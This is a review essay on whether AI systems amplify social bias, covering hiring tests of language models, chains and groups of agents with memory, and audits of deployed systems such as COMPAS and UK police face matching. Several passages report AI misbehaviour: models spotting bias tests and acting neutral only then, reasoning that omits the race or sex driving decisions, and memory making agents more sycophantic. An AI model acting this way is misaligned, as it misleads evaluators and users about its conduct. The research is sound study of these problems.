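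Developers often train a language model further on people's choices between pairs of its answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that this step can amplify a bias when as few as 5% of the pairs favour the biased answer. They leave open whether this happens in ordinary training.

A review by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argues that cleaner training data will not be enough, because language models exaggerate human biases and add new ones. Its most striking example of exaggeration is a study in which researchers gave several widely used models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models were more likely to give speakers of African American English low-status jobs, convict them and sentence them to death. The stereotypes behind these judgments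 were more negative than any people today willingly express.

However, people may hide their prejudices from researchers, and a model's training text may contain views that few would now admit to. Evidence that a model exaggerates the prejudices people report is therefore only weak evidence that it exaggerates those in its training data. To support the claim about training data, Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite a study of image generators, but that study used real-world statistics as its baseline, a practice that Roos and colleagues criticise.

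The evidence for new biases does not depend on such a baseline. Language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues think this preference is unlikely to come from the training data. In hiring, it could favour applicants who had a model write their CV. Models have also developed preferences between invented groups whose members were equally good candidates. They could not have learned these preferences from their training data, because the groups did not exist.

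The review also claims that many biases grow with each new generation of models. Tests of hiring decisions give a more mixed picture.

### Matched CVs

Experiments on single models copy a method that economists use to test employers for bias. Researchers send out applications that are identical except for a name suggesting race or sex, and count the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points in an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications. To test a language model, researchers put the same CV into the prompt under different names and ask for a decision, a score or a salary.

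If only the name differs, a consistent gap must come from the name, but not necessarily from race or sex alone, because a name also suggests education, income and citizenship. A gap in the test also does not prove harm in a workplace, because the test leaves out the employer's own instructions, the other applicants and the staff who decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) similarly notes that many audits report which groups a model links to which occupations without showing that any decision would change.

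In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that software can pick out the CVs most similar to a job description. They used more than 500 CVs from nine occupations and selected the closest 10% for each job. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test comparing the two.

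The results depended heavily on how common the names were. To mirror the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they used equally frequent names, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and white names in only 22.2%. Using equally frequent names better isolates the effect of race. But if Black applicants' names are rarer in the text that models learn from, a model that scores rare names lower will still disadvantage those applicants.

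### A preference that reversed

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 chat models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job adverts and asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, recommended interviews for candidates with white-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-associated names, and for men 1.92 points more often than for women.

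Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear racial gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

Average gaps understate how often the name mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of all pairs. It chose the candidate with the Black-associated name in about 2,180 of these and the one with the white-associated name in about 1,460. Most of these decisions cancel out in the average, leaving the gap of 3 points.

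Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back towards it. This is a conjecture, because they did not vary the training, and GPT-3.5 is their only model from 2023. Tests on finished models cannot connect a gap to particular training data. Assuming such a connection is risky, since the reversed preference, for Black applicants, cannot be a simple copy of hiring records in which employers favoured white ones. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers still lack studies that link imbalances in training data to a model's bias across every stage of training.

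The same model can show opposite gender biases in different tests. GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' test, but in JobFair, a set of tests based on real anonymised CVs, it was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). Seven of the ten models tested with JobFair were biased against men in at least one of those industries. David Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all the models favoured women.

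### Hiring, pay and wording

The result also depends on what researchers ask the model to decide. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, and rated her better qualified, yet recommended paying her less. Some offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered men. An employer that checked only such a model's selection rates would conclude that it disadvantaged men.

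Keita and colleagues found a smaller pay gap in the same direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a salary for each version. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

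Besides the name, the male and female versions differed in title, pronouns and some stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effect of the name line from that of the wording, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the CVs and also paired the male name line with the female wording and the female name line with the male wording. The table gives the results for four models acting as an ordinary recruiter.

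| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male wording | Combined pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The male wording raised the salary in every model, including those answering as the senior expert. In that role, the male name line had a clear effect only on Llama. The effect of wording matters outside the test because men and women describe themselves differently. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's CVs were more likely to contain words like "cared" or "volunteered", and men's CVs words like "repaired" or "competed". Such words are proxies for sex, so removing names might not close the pay gap.

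Comparing named candidates only with each other can also miss an effect that they share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included a copy of each CV with no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the CV had a name, whether the name was male or female, and whether it suggested a Black, Hispanic or white applicant. A Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher when the CV had a male or female name. A comparison of men with women would show little of either effect.

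Most of these tests cover only race and sex. *FairCoder* (2025) used programming tasks to test models and found that preferences between men and women varied by model, but most models preferred younger candidates.

### Adding a real company

An instruction not to discriminate can remove a model's bias in a short, artificial prompt but fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks included such an instruction in every test in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). With a bare prompt, the gaps between Black and white candidates' interview rates were close to zero. When they added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, the gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B and reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

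When Karvonen and Marks asked these commercial models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap that emerged favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity, which had been the obvious possible cause.

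Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the suggested race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so reading it would not have exposed the bias.

The wording of a job advert can also affect a model's bias. In tests of models that anyone can download, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traces gender bias to whether an advert used assertive or caring vocabulary, and racial bias to whether its language was inclusive or culturally coded. The same model could therefore be biased differently for two vacancies at the same employer if their adverts are worded differently.

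### Tests on recent models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases. The models were Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, which are free to download, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers wanted to test whether an earlier result from charitable aid applied more generally. In that result, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. A general pattern of this kind could explain why earlier hiring studies disagreed.

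Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance. In hiring, Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher than white-associated ones on a five-point scale, and the shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

A true difference in scores of that size, about 0.04 standard deviations, could still affect whom a very selective employer chooses. If scores followed a bell curve, the favoured group's selection rate would be about 7% higher than the other group's when the employer took the top 10% of applicants, and 11% higher when it took the top 1%. Both gaps would satisfy the four-fifths rule.

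In rankings of four candidates, the one whose application was listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect comparable to or larger than any difference by race or sex in the experiment. An employer that lists candidates alphabetically would give some of them a small, arbitrary advantage.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the traditional matched test may no longer work when a model ranks the candidates together. When given four copies of one application under names suggesting different races, the models ranked them all equal every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on disguised lists, in which the names appeared on applications of varying quality. The models described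 these as bias tests without being asked only 2% of the time.

The lack of a clear gap is good evidence about hiring decisions made with short prompts. The rankings of loan applicants and patients were less precise and could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the charitable-aid study. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic applications in each field, signalled race and sex through names alone, and mostly turned off the models' reasoning. They also left out the company details that produced large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests, so an employer that adds such details would need to retest the model with its own prompt.

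## Experiments on agents with memory and on groups of agents

In the tests of single models, each request started afresh, so a biased answer did not affect later ones. When a language model works as an agent, it may save a biased answer in its memory or pass it to another agent, and later decisions then build on that answer. This feedback loop doesn't require retraining, because only the model's input changes.

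*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes how this works in personal agents, which run on a user's computer and automate everyday tasks. The agent writes notes to a file, and the software adds them to the agent's instructions in every later session. For example, a recruitment agent might see a manager shortlist three men and note "prefers male candidates". Its next search would then favour men, the manager would shortlist more of them, and the note would look more accurate. An agent can make similar guesses about applicants. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a request to correct a person's records would not correct such a guess, because no record contains it.

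Memory can also make agents more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the average failure rate on a sycophancy test rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it, although every stored memory was true. *Recalling Too Well* reports two to four times as much sycophancy on scientific questions with memory systems as with a plain chat history. These results don't measure discrimination, but a sycophantic agent may also agree with its user's prejudices.

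### A chain of agents choosing between candidates

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested whether bias grows as agents pass their reasoning along. They took 70 scenarios, such as a visa application or a kidney transplant, from a discrimination test by the AI company Anthropic, and gave each scenario three candidates of different ages, genders and races. An agent had to divide a probability of 100% among the candidates and give a reason. In the simplest test, four copies of one model worked in a chain, and each read the scenario and the reasoning of every agent before it. They ran this test with each of eight models.

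They measured bias with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For k candidates, with their probabilities p sorted from lowest to highest, the formula is:

G = Σ (2l − k − 1) p(l) / (k − 1), summed over l = 1 to k

With three candidates, this is the highest probability minus the lowest. An agent that answers 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.4, and one that answers 70%, 20% and 10% scores 0.6. The paper's worked examples give 0.267 and 0.400 for these answers because they divide by k instead of k − 1, as in the formula. The error does not affect the main results, which use the relative Gini coefficient. This is an agent's average score divided by the first agent's average. With either divisor, the second answer scores 1.5 times as much as the first.

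The average score rose by 22% to 65% from the first agent to the fourth in seven of the models. GPT-4o-mini had the largest rise. If the results follow the worked examples, its gap between the most and least favoured candidates grew from about 15 to 24 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 20%, so the paper's description of amplification as consistent is too strong.

Larger systems usually amplified bias more. Li and colleagues connected four networks in sequence, with agents playing roles such as doctor, lawyer and summariser. In the four models tested, the final bias score was between 1.65 and 2.6 times the first agent's. At least half of the increase came in the first network, which suggests that the effect was levelling off.

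Li and colleagues also added the sentence "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society" to one visa scenario. Without it, a Gemini model gave the 40-year-old applicant 40% and the applicants aged 60 and 90 each 30%. With it, the first agent answered 60%, 30% and 10%, and the next three each answered 70%, 20% and 10%. Li and colleagues call the sentence neutral, but it is about age, one of the traits on which the applicants differed. Most of the change also appeared in the first agent's answer, before the chain could amplify anything.

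### Does a firmer choice mean more bias?

The Gini coefficient counts any firm choice as bias. In the kidney scenario, the agents preferred a 50-year-old to patients of 80 and 90 because a younger patient would probably benefit for longer. The probability of choosing the 50-year-old rose from 80% to 90% along the chain. Some people would call this age discrimination and others would call it sound medicine, but the coefficient is the same either way.

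The prompts also included an instruction to consider age, race and gender, which an employer would normally forbid. Some scenarios had other flaws. In one about choosing a team leader, only one candidate was described as having launched a successful diversity initiative. In another, agents had to decide whether to suspend a user's account and then which user to "prioritize", so it is unclear whether being chosen was good or bad.

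A higher score also does not show that one group does worse overall. A chain could become more confident about an older man in one scenario and a younger woman in the next, and both changes would count as amplification. Li and colleagues tallied the final choices of a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, which favoured younger people, women and Black people. This tally is better evidence of bias against particular groups, but it cannot show how much the chain added. An increase in confidence from 60% to 70% may not change who gets the job, since the same candidate still comes first.

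The eight models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so they were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The experiment is good evidence that chains of these older models became more decisive, but much weaker evidence that they became more discriminatory.

### Groups with no planted bias

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. They compared how 20 groups of three different models treated men and women with how the members of each group did when working alone. The groups predicted either whether people earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a bank's customers were a credit risk. The agents read one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own answers for up to five rounds.

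Discussion usually reduced bias slightly. The median change in the accuracy gap between men and women was a 3% decrease for income and an 8% decrease for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit, and on some measures bias grew as much as tenfold. A tenfold increase may still leave a small gap, for example if the gap grows from 0.3 to 3 percentage points.

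Testing models individually did not show how they would behave as a group. When GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo predicted income alone, their gaps in accuracy between men and women were 10.8 to 11.5 points. Together, their gap was 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on how they discussed the cases. Another trio had gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points alone and 9.2 or 7.7 together. These differences are small for a test with 488 people. If about a third of them were women, changing four predictions about women could move the gap by 2.5 points. Madigan and colleagues are right that a lender should test the whole group, but the test should include far more people.

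### Planting a bias and following it

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced a bias into newer models to test whether a multi-agent system would amplify or suppress it. The agents predicted which students would fail a maths or Portuguese course, and some had hidden instructions to favour either female or male students in borderline cases. The researchers added the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's, both compared with the same system without the instruction. A score of 0.10 means that these two changes total 10 percentage points.

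In the largest system, one agent described patterns in the data and another made predictions. A conventional statistical model made its own predictions, and a judge agent settled disagreements. The table shows the effect of bias in favour of female students in maths. The middle column adds up the results of three tests, each with a different agent biased.

| Model | One biased agent, working alone | Sum of three tests with one biased agent in the system | All three agents in the system biased |
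|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.296 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that interaction between agents amplifies bias beyond the sum of the agents' separate effects, but their results clearly support this only for Gemini 3, whose combined effect was nearly double the sum. The combined effect was smaller than the sum for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, and the difference was within the margin of error for GPT-5.4. In three models, the full system with every agent biased showed about half the effect of one biased agent working alone, or less, and in the other two the effects were similar.

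Much of the protection came from the conventional model. When it and the predicting agent agreed on whether a student would pass, the system used the conventional model's prediction. The judge intervened only when they disagreed. When only the predicting agent was biased, adding the conventional model and the judge reduced the average effect by 74%. Adding only the agent that described the data reduced the effect in three models and increased it in two.

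This defence works against bias that someone has planted in the agents. A conventional model trained on past decisions may have learned the bias in those decisions. The researchers would not detect that bias, because they measure only changes from the system's normal output.

### Stereotypes passed between agents

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, asked four agents questions that the given information could not settle. The correct answer was "unknown", and the two wrong answers relied on stereotypes. The agents answered, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over several rounds. In some tests the agents represented social groups, including rival groups named in the question, and in others they had no group identity. The researchers also varied whether the agents cooperated, debated or competed.

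On one set of questions, GPT-4.1-mini agents representing rival groups avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time when they answered alone. When four such agents competed, only 26.7% of conversations ended without a stereotyped answer. Cooperating agents with no group identity scored 93.1%, the same as a single agent with no group identity.

A group is more likely to fail this measure than a single agent, because one stereotyped answer out of four is enough to fail. Four independent agents that each avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time would all succeed only 56% of the time. But 26.7% is far below that, so competition must have made individual agents more likely to give stereotyped answers. The paper's most striking figures are maxima. For example, the more than threefold increase in stereotyped answers came from a small Qwen model when agents competed.

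These prompts told agents to adopt a social group's values and perspective. Such instructions invite stereotypes, and few employers would have reason to give them. Agents can also develop group loyalties with less encouragement. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups distributed points over ten rounds and came to favour their own group. The study tests whether they were conforming to behaviour they had observed. Such conformity might also help explain why agents in a chain repeat one another's reasoning.

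### A hundred turns with a prejudiced user

In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed single agents over time. They gave six models three memory systems and had each agent answer 100 ordinary exam-style questions. Another model rewrote up to 30% of the questions to include a prejudiced remark. For example, a user might blame a setback at work on a group's supposed faults and then ask for help with an unrelated problem. The agent stored each exchange in memory.

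Every 20 turns, the researchers paused the conversation and tested the agent on their 3,776 decision scenarios. These covered nine kinds of bias, including race, age and disability, and the agent had to give scores from 0 to 100 on matters such as salary or creditworthiness. Within a scenario, only the person's group changed. The researchers did not store the test answers, so testing could not affect later results. They measured the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which would be about 8.2 if three groups averaged 70, 60 and 50.

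The scores of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Llama model barely changed, while those of larger open models drifted. When the share of prejudiced messages was highest, DeepSeek-V3.1's score rose by 5.65 points over 80 turns with a memory system called Mem0, more than three times the 1.72-point rise with another called Letta.

Prejudice about one trait often affected decisions involving other traits. When the messages contained only one kind of bias, 70% of its effects on other kinds of bias were increases. Remarks about age were an exception and often reduced other biases. Ma and colleagues suggest that these remarks made the agent focus on efficiency and pay less attention to traits such as religion.

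The researchers supplied the prejudice through the user's messages, so these results show that an agent can absorb a user's prejudice, but not that bias from its training data grows by itself.

### Tagging memories

Ma and colleagues also tested a remedy called memory tagging. A separate auditor model with no memory inspects the stored text and labels any bias, for instance as "favouring youth". The agent can then treat the remark as the user's opinion rather than as fact. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as auditor, tagging reduced the drift by 43% to 55% across two models and three memory systems, and by more than half in four of the six combinations. With a small Llama model as auditor, tagging mostly failed, and the drift was slightly worse in three combinations. In tests with one of the memory systems, a standing instruction to stay neutral reduced drift by only 4% in DeepSeek and 15% in Claude 3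 Haiku.

The paper is inconsistent about when tagging happens. According to its summary, the check happens when a memory is stored, but according to its description of the method, the auditor inspects memories after the agent retrieves them. A developer would need to know which is correct, because a check at retrieval happens every time the agent uses a memory, while a check at storage happens only once.

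### Learning from a recruiter's choices

An agent's memory can contain bias even when nobody makes a prejudiced remark. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, built a recruitment agent that stored whom each of 1,000 simulated recruiters had shortlisted. They generated these histories from the real proportions of men and women in each profession. When the agent turned a recruiter's request into a search instruction, it included a gender preference 60.5% of the time.

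In one test, the researchers gave the agent ten men and ten women to rank, and scored the ranking by giving higher places more weight. For recruiters who had mostly chosen women, the agent's reordering of the list raised women's share of this weight from 48% to 60%. For recruiters who had mostly chosen men, it raised men's share from 53% to 58%. When the agent also used its memory in the search, women's share reached 79% for recruiters who had mostly chosen women, and men's share reached 69% for those who had mostly chosen men.

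Removing explicit signs of gender from the memories and the candidates' profiles almost eliminated the extra shift from reordering, although words such as "actress" remained. A recruiter's memory usually matched the stereotype of the profession, so the agent may have been following either the memory or the stereotype. Gharat and colleagues also ran each search only once and did not feed the results back into memory, so whether repeated rounds would widen the gap remains untested.

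An agent's memory of its user can also bring out a bias that the model already has. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), models took tests of emotional understanding about people in invented situations. The user's identity should not have affected the answers, but the models answered better when the memory described a privileged user than when it described a disadvantaged one.

### New biases from experience

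An agent can also form a bias from its own results. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models filled 40 jobs with candidates from four invented groups. After each choice, the model learned whether the person had succeeded. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the models often settled early on a group for each type of work and then stopped trying the other groups.

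The researchers measured this on a scale from 0, where each group's jobs are spread evenly over four types, to 2, where each group does only one type. Random choices scored 0.25, people 0.84 and the leading models 1.39 on average. Newer and larger models scored higher than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku.

The cause resembles selective labels in lending, since the model gets no data on how the people it passed over would have done. The pattern varied from run to run, which suggests that the models developed the bias anew each time. The models were also following the researchers' instruction to maximise successful hires, and at a 90% success rate, experimenting offered little benefit. Adding diversity to the stated goal reduced the segregation more reliably than asking for step-by-step reasoning or making the output more random.

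### Which designs amplify bias

Agents seem to become more biased when they read more of one another's output. In Li and colleagues' chains, scores rose faster when each agent saw all the earlier opinions than when it saw only the last one. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with five cooperating agents that represented rival groups. With Llama 3.1 70B, 83.9% of conversations ended free of stereotypes when the agents formed a chain, compared with 70.7% when every agent could read all the others.

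Adding a reviewer gives less reliable protection. In one chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, an agent told to reflect on the earlier analyses cut the Gini coefficient from 0.147 to 0.091, but the agent that wrote the final summary raised it to 0.148. Mixing models did not stop the increase either. After four rounds in a network, the relative score was 2.04 with GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 with DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 with both models.

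The best-supported ways to dampen bias are adding an independent prediction from outside the group, having a capable auditor check agents' memories, and removing explicit gender from a recruitment agent's memory. Competition between agents with rival identities has the clearest harmful effect. The effect of ordinary discussion depends so much on the models that a developer cannot assume it will either amplify or suppress bias.

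None of these results comes from a deployed agent. The experiments used simulated recruiters, invented scenarios and old public datasets, and nobody's job or loan depended on the answers. To find out whether a working agent entrenches bias, an employer could save dated copies of the agent's memory and test the agent on the same applications with each copy and with no memory.

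## Audits of systems in use

An audit measures what a deployed system does, either by examining records of its decisions or by giving it test cases. Auditors can find harm that laboratory experiments only show to be plausible, but they are usually limited to the data that the system's owner or the law makes available.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), one of the best-known audits, studied software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access, obtaining the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and patients in the top 3% of predicted costs automatically qualified for consideration.

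At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The bias came from using cost as the label, because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap in illness would raise the proportion of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

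Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had diagnoses and test results as well as costs. Even these records may understate the gap, since doctors cannot diagnose illnesses in patients they don't see.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. Press reports identified the developer as Optum, which said hospitals should use the cost prediction as only one of several pieces of information when choosing patients.

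### Job advertisements on Facebook

Outsiders can audit some systems without the owner's help. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought advertisements on Facebook. They gave the advertisements the same target audience and budget, so differences in who saw them came from Facebook's delivery system, which predicts who will respond. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The racial make-up of the audience also differed between housing advertisements.

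A skew like this does not prove discrimination, because fewer women than men may have the experience that a lumber job requires. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann addressed this objection in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by advertising pairs of jobs that required the same qualifications but had different proportions of men and women among current staff. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where most are women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a larger share of men than the Instacart one. They found similar skews in two other types of job on Facebook, but none on LinkedIn.

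The researchers could not tell whether the delivery system amplified a bias in its training data, because they did not have Facebook's records of who had clicked on earlier advertisements.

After settling a case with the US Justice Department in 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, introduced software that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts who is shown it afterwards. Meta extended the software to job and credit advertisements. The changes applied in the United States, and a Dutch equality body ruled against Meta over job advertisements in 2025.

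### COMPAS and a copy of COMPAS

ProPublica published the data behind its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, and researchers have argued over the audit ever since. One problem is that the audit had to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending.

ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing the data. It required two years of follow-up for defendants who did not reoffend, but not for those who did, which made reoffending look more common than it was. This hardly affects ProPublica's main finding, since false positive rates cover only people who did not reoffend. But it inflates the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended, the figure Northpointe based its defence on.

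Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that models like COMPAS are more biased than their training data. They used 60,789 scores from ProPublica's data, taken from about 20,000 assessments that each gave separate scores for reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court. They trained a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which scores were high.

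Black people were 2.07 times as likely as everyone else to be rated high-risk in the original scores, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report this change as a fall in the "disparate impact ratio" from 0.48 to 0.37.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested their own regression model rather than COMPAS itself, and the data they call COMPAS's training data consists of scores that COMPAS produced. They showed that a model trained to imitate COMPAS exaggerated the racial gap in COMPAS's scores. Nobody outside the company can test whether COMPAS exaggerated the gap in its own training data, because the exact model is a trade secret. They suggest that COMPAS probably amplifies bias at least as much as their model does, since simple models predict reoffending better than COMPAS, but a less accurate model does not always amplify bias more.

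The paper attributes the amplification to biased arrest data, but its regression predicted COMPAS scores, not arrests. A simpler explanation is that the regression assigned each person the more likely rating, which can widen a gap between groups whenever a model is uncertain.

They also compare their ratios with the four-fifths rule, which is misleading because the rule applies to favourable decisions. Suppose COMPAS rated 40% of Black people and 19% of others high-risk, a ratio of about 0.48. The favourable rating is low-risk, which 60% of Black people and 81% of others would receive, a ratio of 0.74. This is still below the rule's threshold of 0.8, but much closer to it.

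The article defines a high-risk score as six or more in the main text but five or more in the appendix, so it is unclear which cutoff the analysis used. It reports similar results for Hispanic people, with the ratio falling from 0.59 to 0.52. But in a later test on 1,244 people, the tables count 621 as Black and 731 as Hispanic, so at least 108 people were in both groups. If the main analysis used the same groups, the Hispanic result partly repeats the Black result.

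### What to hold equal

Auditors need to compare similar people to make a fair comparison, but they disagree about which differences to adjust for. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that being Black raised a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%, all else equal. They say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables in their appendix do not include previous offences. Other researchers had argued that Black defendants have higher scores partly because they have more prior arrests, and an analysis that leaves out prior arrests cannot rule this out.

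Adjusting for prior arrests could hide some of the bias. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, Black defendants will have committed fewer offences than white defendants with the same number of arrests. Auditors can report the racial gap with and without the adjustment, but they need outside evidence about policing to choose between the two figures.

Mortgage data raises the same difficulty. One of the two researchers had earlier trained a model on American lenders' real decisions from 2019, which the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to report. Lenders were less likely to approve Black applicants, and the model widened the gap. Again, this was a research model that no lender used. The public version of the data also leaves out credit scores, so some of the gap in the lenders' decisions may reflect credit history, which may itself reflect earlier discrimination.

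### Testing the police's face-matching software

British police share a collection of about 19 million custody photographs, called the Police National Database. Officers with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, can search it with software made by Cognitec. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a facial recognition test from the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory describes searching for photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

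When the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database, so any match was wrong. The software gives each match a similarity score and returns only matches above a threshold the police choose. The table shows how often the 3,914 searches returned at least one wrong match.

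| Person searched for | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no wrong matches but missed more of the correct ones. It missed 13% for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers.

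Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that wrong matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That is true at a setting of 0.80. At 0.70, the rate for Black women is less than five times the rate for white women, but the gap in percentage points is nearly six times as wide as at 0.80.

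The ratio of 100 is also uncertain. The error rate for white volunteers, 0.80, equals its standard error, which suggests that all their wrong matches came from one woman. If one more white woman had been wrongly matched as often, the ratio could have halved. The gap is much more certain, because the error rate for Black women would be about 5% even at the low end of its margin of error.

### Who appears in the wrong matches

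A wrong match mainly affects the person whose custody photograph resembles the picture, because they may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so whom the police search for affects who is wrongly matched. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong matches and white men 4%. The laboratory then adjusted the mix of searches to reflect arrests in England and Wales.

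| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top-ranked wrong matches |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
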